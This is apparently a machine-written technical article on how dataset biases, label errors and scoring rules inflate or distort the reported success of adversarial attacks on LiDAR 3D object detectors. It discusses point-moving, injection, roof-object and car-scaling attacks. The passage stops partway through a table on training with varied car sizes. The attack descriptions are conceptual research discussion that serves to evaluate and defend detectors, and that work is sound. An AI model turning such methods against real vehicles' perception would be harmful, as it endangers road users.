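# Dataset biases in LiDAR driving benchmarks and the measured success of adversarial attacks

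## What does it mean for an attack on a LiDAR detector to succeed?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR sensor, and each scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The car's detector is a trained model that takes in the point cloud and outputs a 3D box around each car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds. An adversarial attack deliberately changes this input to make the detector miss a real object or report one that is not there.

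Researchers mostly test these attacks on a few public datasets of labelled driving data, above all KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. The success rate they report depends on the detector, but also on how big the cars in the dataset are, how far away they are, how many LiDAR points fall on them, and which of them the annotators labelled. A high rate can therefore come from a weakness in the detector's design or from a gap in the dataset, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

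### From laser pulses to points

A spinning LiDAR fires infrared pulses from a vertical stack of lasers while the unit turns. When a pulse hits a surface, some of the light comes back, and the delay gives the distance. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, describe the raw output as a grid with one row per beam and one column per measurement in the turn. Each cell holds a distance r, a horizontal angle α, a vertical angle φ and the strength of the reflection. Ordinary trigonometry turns the cell into a point in space:

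x = r cos φ cos α, y = r cos φ sin α, z = r sin φ

A LiDAR's beams fan out, so its points get sparser with distance. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that the sensor on the KITTI car, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees vertically, turns ten times a second and collects about 1.3 million points a second. Each beam therefore records roughly 2,000 points per turn, or one every 0.18 degrees, and the beams are about 0.43 degrees apart if evenly spaced. On a surface 10 m away that faces the sensor, neighbouring points are about 3 cm apart horizontally and 7 cm apart vertically. At 50 m, the gaps are about 15 cm and 37 cm. The number of points on an object falls with the square of the distance, so the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high would catch nearly 1,200 points at 10 m but fewer than 50 at 50 m.

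With other sensors, the points become sparse at shorter distances. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) used a LiDAR with 32 beams over 40 degrees. At 50 m its rows of points are more than a metre apart, so one or two rows would land on the same car.

Light also travels in straight lines, so the sensor only measures surfaces that face it. No pulse reaches the region behind a car, and the point cloud is empty there. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists other reasons for a missing return: the material absorbed the pulse, let it through, or was out of range. An empty patch may therefore be a shadow or a pane of glass, and the patch alone isn't enough to tell which. The far side of a car usually has no points on it either, so the detector has to estimate where the bounding box should end, based on the cars in its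 training data.

### Three designs of detector

Point-based detectors, such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD, work on the raw points. They sample these points, compute features describing each sampled point's surroundings, and predict boxes from those features.

Voxel-based detectors divide the space around the car into small 3D cells called voxels. They summarise the points in each non-empty voxel, most often by averaging them, and then run convolutions over the grid, the same sliding-filter operation used in image recognition.

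Pillar-based detectors, of which PointPillars is the standard example, divide the scene into vertical columns in place of cells. This produces a flat picture from above, which needs only 2D convolutions. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) trained a PointPillars baseline when they introduced Waymo Open in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*. They used a picture of 512 by 512 columns, each 33 cm wide, and a template box for vehicles 4.73 m long, 2.08 m wide and 1.77 m high. Detectors of this kind predict corrections to a template, so an assumption about the normal size of a car is built in before training begins.

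### Boxes, overlap and average precision

A box consists of a centre, a length, a width, a height, a heading and a class. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold below which boxes do not count.

To decide whether a box is right, most benchmarks compare it with the annotator's box by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = shared volume of the two boxes ÷ their combined volume

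The usual IoU thresholds are 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, both in KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* and in the tests that Sun and colleagues ran on Waymo Open. The car threshold is stricter than it sounds. A box with the right centre and heading that is 12 per cent too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.68 and fails. For a 4 m car, a box with the right size and heading also fails if it is 75 cm too far forward.

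NuScenes instead counts a box as correct if its centre lies close enough to the labelled centre on the ground plane, and averages the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Caesar and colleagues wanted to separate detection from errors of size and heading, and they note that a small shift can bring the IoU of a pedestrian's box to zero. They also scored the same published detectors under both rules. Under IoU, no detector scored above zero on pedestrians or bicycles, so the detectors could not be ranked on those classes. Under centre distance, a camera-based method beat the LiDAR methods on bicycles.

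Average precision (AP) sums up a detector's accuracy for one class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold brings in more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, then

AP = ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

or in words, the area under the precision–recall curve after smoothing out its dips. The mean over classes is mAP. Benchmarks approximate the area in different ways: KITTI moved from 11 recall positions to 40 in October 2019, so AP figures from before and after that date do not compare directly. Perfect recall is not always possible, either. In KITTI's hardest category, people could not recognise about 2 per cent of the labelled boxes.

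### Four ways to attack, and how to count success

An attack can move points, add points, remove points, or put a physical object into the scene for the sensor to scan.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, tested the three digital kinds of attack on eight detectors, using KITTI and Waymo. Their point-moving attack shifts each point by no more than a set distance, 10 cm in their illustrations, and does not target a particular object. Any departure from the labels counts as success, whether a missed car, a false one or a box in the wrong place. They found this attack generally stronger than adding or removing points.

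Other attacks are designed to cause one specific error. A hiding attack tries to make a real object go undetected. An obvious way to do this is to remove points from a car, which leaves the detector little to work from. An injection attack adds points so that the detector reports an object where there is none. Kim and Kaur describe the danger that the car then brakes hard for no reason and injures its passengers.

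Most physical attacks on LiDAR try to hide objects from the detector. Tu and colleagues (2020) and Abdelfattah and colleagues (2021) misled detectors by putting adversarial objects on the roofs of vehicles. Zhang and colleagues attribute that success to a lack of relevant training data, and say that data augmentation (adding altered or synthetic examples to the training set) can reduce it. If they are right, a good part of the measured effect comes from the dataset. Cars with unusual objects on their roofs are rare in driving data, so a detector may do badly on them even when the object wasn't designed to fool it.

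The attack success rate (ASR) is in principle simple:

ASR = targets for which the attack causes the intended error ÷ all targets

A hiding attack counts as successful when no box above the confidence threshold overlaps the target's label well enough, and an injection attack when a box appears at or near the chosen spot. Each part of these definitions involves a choice, and studies differ on, for example, whether objects the detector had already missed count as targets. The thresholds also affect the result. If the required overlap is an IoU of 0.7, a car whose box had an IoU of 0.71 before the attack counts as hidden after the box shifts slightly, even though the detector still reports a vehicle in almost exactly the right place and the shift would hardly affect how a planner brakes for it.

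Even when detectors are compared on the same data, a low success rate can reflect either a robust detector or an attack poorly suited to it. Zhang and colleagues found that voxel-based detectors held up better than point-based ones when the attack moved points, but they trace part of the difference to the attack. Once a detector has averaged the points in a cell, the attack can no longer tailor its changes to single points, so it is a weaker attack on that detector. In one of their transfer tests, changes computed on a different task did significantly more damage to voxel-based detectors than the direct attack did.

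### The datasets

KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open label objects with boxes. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) gives a class to every point in scans from KITTI's driving sequences instead of providing boxes. It is mainly used to train models that label points, and it covers the full circle around the car, while KITTI's boxes cover only what the front camera shows. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun) introduced the KITTI benchmark, and KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* gives the size of its 3D version.

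| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Karlsruhe, Germany | Boston; Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Karlsruhe, Germany |
| LiDAR | One Velodyne HDL-64E, 64 beams | One, 32 beams | Five: one on top, four short-range; beam count not stated | One Velodyne HDL-64E, 64 beams |
| Frames | 7,481 training, 7,518 test | About 40,000 annotated | About 230,000 annotated | 23,201 training, 20,351 test |
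| Labelled field of view | Front camera's view only | 360° | All directions, up to 75 m | 360° |
| Main classes | Car, pedestrian, cyclist (8 annotated) | 10 for detection, including car, truck, bus, pedestrian, bicycle (23 annotated) | Vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, sign | 28, including road, building, vegetation, car, person |
| Objects with few or no points | No minimum stated; annotators marked boxes from "visible" to "fully occluded" | Label requires at least one LiDAR or radar point | Scoring ignores boxes without points; boxes with five or fewer count as harder | Labels belong to points, so an object without points has no label |
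| Dataset paper | Geiger and colleagues | Caesar and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Behley and colleagues |

The datasets also differ greatly in point density, which the frame counts don't show. Sun and colleagues report an average of 177,000 points per frame in Waymo Open, 120,000 in KITTI and 34,000 in nuScenes. An attack that adds or removes a fixed number of points therefore changes a much larger share of a nuScenes scan than of a Waymo scan.

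The rules in the second-last row also differ more than they seem to. In nuScenes, a single radar return is enough for an object to be labeled, so a box can contain no LiDAR points, and it is unclear what a detector learns from such a box. Waymo Open excludes these boxes from the score. KITTI sorts objects by their height in the camera image and how much of them is hidden or cut off, not by their number of LiDAR points, even though a LiDAR detector uses only those points.

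### Dataset bias and confounders

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset contains and the conditions a detector will encounter. Every dataset has some bias. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on the wrong features, distinguishes patterns that exist in the world from patterns introduced by sampling, which arise whenever a dataset's builders do not sample completely at random.

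The builders of driving datasets do not try to sample traffic at random. Geiger and colleagues made the KITTI recordings on five days in September and October 2011, all in daylight, in and around one city. For the object benchmark, they then picked images by a formula that favours many unobstructed objects and a wide spread of orientations. Caesar and colleagues chose the 1,000 nuScenes scenes by hand, looking for dense traffic, rare classes and dangerous situations. These are sensible ways to build a benchmark, since most driving is uneventful, but they make the cars in it an unrepresentative sample of the cars on the road.

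*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends using "confounder" in its strict causal sense, to mean a common cause of two things that makes them appear linked. Many machine-learning papers use the word more loosely. For attack studies, the useful meaning is a factor that affects the measured success rate and whose effect people mistake for that of the attack or the detector's design.

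A study can count a detector's failure as a successful attack when the failure comes from the training data. Suppose a detector has trained only on small cars, about 4 m long. A researcher puts an adversarial object on the roof of a 6 m pickup truck, and the detector returns a box 4 m long. If the box has the right width, height and heading and lies wholly inside the labelled box, its IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. That is below the 0.7 threshold, so the truck counts as missed and the study records a successful attack. But the detector might well have returned the same short box with nothing on the roof, because it had never trained on long vehicles.

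Under the nuScenes rule, the same output would mostly count as a correct detection. The centre of a 4 m box inside a 6 m one can be at most 1 m off along its length, which is within three of the four distance limits. The attack would count as a success on one benchmark and largely as a failure on another, with the same truck, points and detector. A second detector trained on plenty of pickups would probably get the length right and look more robust, even if its architecture were identical.

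## Do success rates count objects the detector had already missed?

The pickup truck in the last example may be a clean miss, meaning a labelled object that the detector fails to find even without an attack. If so, the attack did not cause the detector to miss it. Studies use different formulas for the attack success rate, so some would still count the truck as a success and others would leave it out. The choice of formula can double the rate computed from the same detections.

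### Three formulas

Suppose a study attacks N labelled objects. Without the attack, the detector misses C of them. Under attack it misses M, and B of those were clean misses. The raw rate divides all misses under attack by all targets:

raw rate = M ÷ N

The conditional rate covers only the objects that the detector found before the attack:

conditional rate = (M − B) ÷ (N − C)

Other studies don't count objects at all. They take an accuracy score, usually AP, before and after the attack (p_o and p_a) and report how much of it the attack removed:

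relative fall = (p_o − p_a) ÷ p_o

Take 1,000 labelled cars, of which the detector misses 200 in the clean scans and 320 under attack:

| | Found under attack | Missed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found before | 670 | 130 | 800 |
| Missed before | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The raw rate is 320/1,000, or 32 per cent, but 190 of those 320 "successes" were cars the detector had already missed before the attack. The conditional rate is 130/800, or 16.25 per cent. Recall drops from 80 to 68 per cent, a relative fall of 15 per cent. This is slightly below the conditional rate because the detector found ten previously missed cars under attack, and the relative fall subtracts these gains from the losses.

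Those ten cars also suggest that some detections flip after any small change to the points. Some of the 130 losses are probably flips of this kind, which the conditional rate counts as successes for the attack.

AP reflects missed cars less directly than recall does, because it also drops when the attack produces false boxes or when correct boxes lose confidence and rank below false ones. A 15 per cent fall in AP therefore doesn't mean that the attack hid 15 per cent of the cars.

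### Who uses which

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated laser attacks, uses the raw rate for attacks that remove points. Read literally, its formula includes objects the detector misses even without an attack. However, its curves over time start at zero on clean frames, which would be odd if the detectors missed any targets in those frames.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, define the success rate as the relative fall in mAP. Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison of eight detectors, report the mAP ratio p_a ÷ p_o, which is one minus the relative fall. Their strongest point-moving attack cut PointPillars from 67.22 to 4.89 mAP on KITTI, a ratio of 7.28 per cent and so a relative fall of about 93 per cent. (Their running text prints the ratio as 72.82 per cent,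 evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

Their ratios can also exceed 100 per cent. In one configuration, the mAP of the voxel-based detector SECOND under attack was 103.19 per cent of its clean value, which would be a success rate of about minus 3 per cent. A negative rate can describe a change in accuracy but not the share of cars that the attack hid.

Cheng and colleagues also reduce the number of cars missed before the attack by keeping only KITTI cars with more than ten LiDAR points, which leaves 25,844 of 28,742. The cars they drop are the ones a detector is most likely to miss. Unlike the conditional rate, this filter keeps the same targets for every detector.

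The tests on KITTI-CARLA, a simulated dataset without labelled boxes, use the victim detector's own boxes from the clean scans as ground truth, provided that these overlap well enough with points labelled as cars. A car that the detector misses in the clean scan gets no reference box, so it isn't counted. The detector's ordinary errors of size and position aren't counted either, because the reference boxes already include them. The KITTI rates therefore measure lost accuracy against human labels, while the KITTI-CARLA rates measure change from the detector's output on the clean scans.

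### How much do clean misses inflate the rate?

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing studies overstate the success of attacks by counting objects the detector had already missed in the clean point cloud. It also argues that they fail to count attacks that leave the class correct but remove most of the detector's confidence. The paper excludes the objects already missed and counts an attack on any other object as a success if the detector gets the class wrong, or gets it right with a confidence below 0.15.

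The argument about clean misses is sound, and the size of the effect follows from the definitions. Let c be the share of targets that are clean misses, s the share of clean misses that stay missed under attack, and q the conditional rate. Then

raw rate − conditional rate = c × (s − q)

In the example, c is 0.2, s is 0.95 and q is 0.1625, so the gap is 15.75 percentage points. The gap is large when the detector misses many objects without the attack and the attack is weak. With the same c and s, a conditional rate of 5 per cent becomes a raw rate of 23 per cent, while 90 per cent becomes only 91. An attack that does nothing has a raw rate of 20 per cent, since every clean miss stays missed.

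Counting objects the detector had already missed can distort comparisons between detectors. On clean nuScenes data, Chandorkar and colleagues report an mAP of 35.9 for PointPillars and 70.5 for FocalFormer3D, a newer detector. PointPillars probably misses many more objects before any attack, so counting those misses as successes would make it look less robust even if the attack made both detectors miss the same share of the objects they had originally found.

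Chandorkar and colleagues support their threshold of 0.15 with a sensitivity table. The top rows give success rates averaged over their four detectors, and the bottom row gives the range of absolute differences between their rate and what they call the standard one, on Waymo Open:

| | Threshold 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.512 | 0.543 |
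| Adding points | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Moving points | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| Removing points | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.541 |
| Difference from standard rate (Waymo) | – | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.07 | – |

They take the unchanged success rates between thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 as evidence that 0.15 is a good boundary. But the rates may match to three decimals for all four attacks simply because the detectors returned almost no boxes with a confidence in that range. They also give a reason that seems better: planning software typically accepts boxes down to a confidence of 0.10 or 0.15, so a drop to 0.18 shouldn't count as a lost object.

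At a confidence threshold of 0.15, their rate and the standard one differ by at most 0.02. The table can't show how much clean misses matter, because it varies only the confidence threshold and never adds or removes clean misses while holding the confidence rule fixed. Leaving out clean misses lowers the rate, while counting low-confidence detections as successes raises it, so an absolute difference near zero could mean that both effects are small or that they cancel out.

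The formula above gives a rough estimate of how many targets were clean misses. If the conditional rate is about 0.5, as is typical of three of the four attacks, and nearly all clean misses stay missed, a gap of 0.02 implies only about 4 per cent. That looks low for four detectors with clean mAPs between 58.4 and 71.9 on Waymo, even though a detector that reports many false boxes can combine high recall with a modest mAP. Either the standard rate already left out most clean misses, or the two changes partly cancelled.

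The comparison also leaves out the conditions where inflation of the success rate should be worst. It covers Waymo but not nuScenes, where PointPillars does much worse on clean data, and it omits LiDAttack, the only black-box attack in the study, which mostly lowered AP by less than 3 per cent. For an attack that weak, nearly all the misses in a raw rate would be clean misses, meaning objects the detector had already missed without the attack. A better test would compute four rates from the same detections, including and excluding clean misses, each with and without the confidence rule.

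The conditional rate also has a drawback, because it tests each detector on a different set of targets. Suppose detector A finds 600 easy cars and loses 60 of them under attack, a conditional rate of 10 per cent. Detector B finds the same 600 and another 200 that are far away or half hidden. It loses 60 of the easy cars and 80 of the hard ones, or 17.5 per cent of its 800. B looks less robust, although it still finds 660 cars under attack to A's 540, and the two did equally well on the cars they had both found. The relative fall in recall has the same problem. To compare detectors, a study can compute the rate over the objects that all of them found in the clean scans, and report separately how each did on the rest.

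### Errors in the labels

All of these formulas treat the labels as correct. Audits have found many labeling errors, though the number depends heavily on what counts as an error.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators go through all 7,481 KITTI training images again, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Compared with the new labels, the old ones had these errors, as a share of the original number of labels:

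| Error in KITTI's image labels | All objects | Clear cases at least 40 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Misaligned box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The 57.4 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes objects in areas that KITTI marks as "don't care", where the original annotators weren't trying to label everything, and because most of the missing objects are small or unclear. The 5.5 per cent of clearly visible objects with misaligned boxes may be more troubling for attack studies. Both percentages are for 2D boxes in camera images, so they don't apply directly to KITTI's 3D boxes.

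Changing the labels also changed which camera detector scored higher on KITTI. RT-DETR-L, which was trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 AP, while the general-purpose Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Which objects count as missed before any attack therefore depends on the annotators as well as the detector.

Two smaller audits of KITTI also found annotation errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18 per cent of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. *AutoVDC* (2025) identified 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set, including misplaced boxes, objects almost completely out of the camera's sight, and a van labelled as a car.

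In *LMD*, Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) collected LiDAR detections that counted as false positives, ranked them by how likely they were to be correct, and checked the top 100 by hand. On nuScenes, 43 of the 100 were label errors, compared with 3 in a random sample of 100. These are shares of apparent false positives, not of all labels. They also found label errors on KITTI with the same method.

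*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes in the Lyft Level 5 dataset. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car, so distance doesn't explain all the omissions. None of these audits covers Waymo Open.

Each kind of labelling error affects the success rate differently. An unlabelled car is not a target, so hiding it changes neither the raw nor the conditional rate. But hiding it raises AP, because the detector's correct box had counted as a false positive and removing it improves precision. If a labelled object barely registers on the sensor, the detector tends to miss it every time, even without an attack. Such misses inflate the raw rate but are excluded from the conditional one. If a van is mislabelled "car" and the attack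 changes the detector's output from "car" to "van", the attack counts as a success even though the new output is correct.

Misplaced boxes are harder to deal with, and moving objects are especially at risk of them. A spinning LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. The label refers to a single moment, but the laser may have hit the car earlier or later in the turn. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in two other driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. The study covered only ten sequences from each dataset and used the fastest ones from Argoverse 2, so the average error across Argoverse 2 is probably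 smaller.

Adding random errors of the measured size to the Argoverse 2 validation labels lowered the AP of VoxelNeXt, a voxel-based detector, from 30.5 to 26.0. By the relative-fall formula, this is an attack success rate of 15 per cent, even though there was no attack and the detector and point clouds were unchanged.

### When a small shift counts as a hidden car

Leaving out clean misses doesn't solve the problem of misplaced boxes, because many of these objects count as found before the attack, but only just. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but lies a distance d too far forward or back, then for a car of length L

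IoU = (L − d) ÷ (L + d)

An annotator might place the box of a 4 m car 60 cm too far back, while the detector places its box exactly on the car. The IoU is 0.74, so the car counts as found. If an attack then moves the detector's box 15 cm forward, the IoU drops to 0.68, and the car counts as hidden even in the conditional rate. Moving the box 15 cm backward would have raised the IoU to 0.80. The same thing happens when the label is right and the detector was 60 cm off before the attack.

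There is less room for error sideways. A box for a car 1.8 m wide fails the 0.7 threshold once the box is 32 cm too far to one side, even if it is otherwise correct.

Height matters only in some scores. A 3D score compares volumes, while a bird's-eye score compares the outlines of the boxes on the ground and ignores how tall they are. Cheng and colleagues report both for clean KITTI data at an IoU of 0.7:

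| Detector | 3D mAP | Bird's-eye mAP | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.57 | 86.76 | 9.19 |
| PointRCNN | 78.67 | 85.67 | 7.00 |
| SECOND | 81.82 | 88.72 | 6.90 |
| PV-RCNN | 84.37 | 88.92 | 4.55 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 85.66 | 89.15 | 3.49 |

PointPillars thus positions many boxes accurately in the ground plane but gets their height or vertical position wrong. This matters for attacks that put an object on a car's roof. If the detector treats the object as part of the car and returns a 2.2 m high box for a 1.5 m high car, the 3D IoU is at most 0.68 and the car counts as hidden, even though the box can match the label perfectly when viewed from above.

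The confidence threshold also has to be the same before and after the attack. Otherwise, a car that the detector reports with a confidence of 0.14 both times could count as found in the clean scan and hidden in the attacked one.

A study can measure how much of its success rate comes from small box shifts by recomputing the conditional rate at lower IoU thresholds, such as 0.5 and 0.3, for the same set of initially detected cars. If the rate is high at 0.7 and close to zero at 0.3, the attack mostly moves or resizes boxes, and the detector still reports nearly all of the cars.

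## Do attacks exploit the narrow range of car sizes in the data?

Some attacks mainly exploit the narrow range of car sizes in the data. If an attacker shrinks every car in KITTI by 20 per cent, a standard detector misses about three quarters of the cars it had found before, at least by the usual scoring. The detector estimates the unseen sides of a car from the cars in its training data, which are mostly similar in size. Researchers first noticed how much car size matters when they moved detectors from one country's data to another's, with no attack involved.

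### German cars and American cars

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained a separate version of PointRCNN on each of five driving datasets and tested every version on all five. On unobstructed cars within 30 m, the version trained on KITTI scored 82.5 AP on KITTI but 11.9 on Waymo Open, where the version trained on Waymo scored 85.3. The Waymo version scored 13.1 on KITTI.

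The cars in KITTI are smaller than those in the other four datasets. The last two columns below show the IoU that an average KITTI box would have with an average car from each dataset if the detector placed it perfectly:

| Dataset | Length (m) | Width (m) | Height (m) | 3D IoU | Bird's-eye IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Argoverse | 4.51 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
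| nuScenes | 4.64 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 0.613 | 0.693 |
| Lyft | 4.73 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 0.624 | 0.698 |
| Waymo Open | 4.80 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 0.532 | 0.622 |

In 3D, the KITTI box falls below the 0.7 threshold on all four. It comes closer in bird's-eye view. This fits the KITTI version's results on Waymo, where its AP was 45.2 in bird's-eye view and 11.9 in 3D.

Most of the size gap between KITTI and the other datasets reflects real differences between cars. Wang and colleagues found from four years of sales figures that the average car sold in the USA was 75 cm longer, 14 cm wider and 26 cm taller than the average car sold in Germany. The gaps between KITTI and the other datasets are 78 cm in length, 37 cm in width and 20 cm in height. The width gap is more than twice the one in the sales figures, so some of it may come from how annotators drew the boxes. Waymo's averages also include trucks, because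 Waymo labels all vehicles as one class.

The detectors mostly found the cars but got their boxes wrong. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI below 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Giving each detected car its true size, without changing its position or heading, raised the KITTI-trained detector's AP on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1. This closed almost nine tenths of the gap to the Waymo-trained detector's 85.3.

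Although the true size of each car isn't available in practice, average sizes are. Wang and colleagues added the difference in mean length, width and height to every car box in the KITTI training scenes, stretched the points inside to fit, and trained the detector further on the result. Its AP on Waymo rose to 53.3, recovering more than half of the loss with only three averages from the target dataset. Training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it further, to 70.9. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from other differences between the datasets, such as their sensors' sampling patterns, which *GBlobs* (2025) describes as a source of bias.

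Adding the same difference to the predicted boxes, without further training, worked badly. The AP on Waymo reached only 16.2, and in the opposite direction it fell from 13.1 to 3.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that this over-corrects because the predicted sizes had already shifted slightly towards those of the new cars. The detector therefore gets some information about size from the points, but not enough.

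More recent work supports the explanation. *CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) applied the mean-size correction to SECOND. 3D AP rose from 9.3 to 55.5 from Waymo to KITTI, but only from 16.1 to 16.4 from Waymo to nuScenes, whose cars are similar in size to Waymo's. If the extra training alone had caused the gain, it should have appeared in both cases. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) cites the finding as grounds for size-aware processing of trucks and pedestrians.

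### Scaling as an attack

Lu and Radha (2023), in *ScAR*, turned the size bias into an attack. They plotted the volumes of the labelled boxes in KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes and found roughly bell-shaped distributions, with most boxes close to the mean. They then scaled Waymo's boxes and measured how far the new distribution Q lay from the original P, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

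KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Scaling the cars by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 gave JS values of 0.62, 0.35, 0.37 and 0.56. A modest change of scale therefore gives many cars a size that is rare in the original data. These values come from the labels alone, so we can't yet tell from them whether a detector fails on such cars.

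Lu and Radha propose three attacks, which need different amounts of information. The model-aware attack queries the detector and looks for the smallest change to each car that brings the IoU below 0.7. The distribution-aware attack uses only the distribution of box sizes, and rescales the cars until their sizes differ from the original ones by a chosen divergence. The blind attack uses neither and scales every car by the same factor. The first two had these results on SECOND, trained on KITTI without any defence:

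| Attack | Limit | Average change of scale | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-aware | 10% | 0.7% | 29.31% |
| Model-aware | 20% | 9.9% | 81.34% |
| Model-aware | 40% | 27.5% | 94.97% |
| Distribution-aware | Divergence 0.2 | 4.8% | 8.42% |
| Distribution-aware | Divergence 0.4 | 10.4% | 38.90% |
| Distribution-aware | Divergence 0.6 | 12.5% | 70.77% |

Cars that the detector misses even without an attack don't inflate these rates. Each rate equals the relative fall in the same paper's recall figures, from about 76.6 per cent without an attack.

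In the first row, though, the 29 per cent of cars that the attack "hid" changed in scale by only about 2.4 per cent each, if the average counts unchanged cars as zero. That would lower the IoU of an otherwise perfect box only to 0.93. Most of these cars must therefore already have had boxes close to the threshold, and the attack's small change took them across it.

For their main comparison, Lu and Radha used the blind attack with every car enlarged by 20 per cent. SECOND fell from 74.97 to 19.42 AP, PointPillars from 73.76 to 26.81, and Part-A², a third detector, from 76.86 to 25.69. SECOND lost 74 per cent of its AP, but the attack's success rate against it was 36.53 per cent. AP falls further because each badly sized box also counts as a false positive.

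An attack that enlarges cars by 20 per cent is better understood as a test on different cars, because an attacker cannot enlarge a real car. The average Waymo vehicle has the same volume as the average KITTI car scaled up by 23 per cent in each dimension, so using the detector in the United States, where Waymo collected its data, would have about the same effect.

### What the arithmetic predicts

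Suppose a detector always returned a box of the usual size, perfectly centred on the car. If the car is scaled by a factor s, then

IoU = s³ when s is below 1, and 1/s³ when s is above 1

The IoU crosses 0.7 at s = 0.888 and s = 1.126. Such a detector would find every car at a change of 10 per cent and none at 20 per cent. The blind attack on SECOND allows a direct comparison:

| Scale | IoU of the usual box | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
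|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.216 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 100% | 77.23% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0% | 21.00% |
| 1.1 | 0.751 | 0% | 9.09% |
| 1.2 | 0.579 | 100% | 36.53% |
| 1.4 | 0.364 | 100% | 90.38% |

The rate rises steeply between 10 and 20 per cent, where the calculated threshold lies, but it is already above zero before that range and still below 100 per cent after it.

The failures at 10 per cent probably come from ordinary position errors. On a 4 m car, a box of the right size can be 71 cm too far forward before it fails. If the car shrinks by 10 per cent and the box doesn't, the box can be only 28 cm too far forward. If the car grows by 10 per cent, the limit is 36 cm, and this larger margin fits the lower success rate at 1.1.

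Many cars are still detected after a 20 per cent change in size, so the detector can't always be returning a box of the usual size. For a detection to count as correct, the box has to grow by only 6.5 per cent on an enlarged car, a third of the full change, but shrink by 10 per cent on a shrunken one, which is half. This probably explains part of the difference between 36.53 and 77.23 per cent. Cars also vary in size to begin with, and a small hatchback enlarged by a fifth is the size of an ordinary car. The published rates don't separate this effect from the detector's ability to estimate size from the points.

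Scaling a car's point cloud changes the spacing between points but not their number. A real car 20 per cent smaller in each dimension would return about a third fewer points. Some failures may therefore come from the unusual spacing rather than the car's size.

The arithmetic predicts no failures for 20 per cent changes at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but Lu and Radha report success only at 0.7. In their illustration of the attack, four cars count as failures although each has a box that partly overlaps the label.

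### Training on more sizes

Lu and Radha defend against the attack by rescaling the cars in the training set so that their sizes are spread evenly across a range around the mean, then training the same detector on them. With a range of 40 per cent either side of the mean, SECOND scored 75.52 AP on clean KITTI data and 75.60 with every car enlarged by 20 per cent, so the attack no longer lowered its score.

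The recall figures show how closely the protection follows the range of sizes in training:

| Scale of the test cars | Original training | Sizes within 20% of the mean | Sizes within 40% of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 49.13 |
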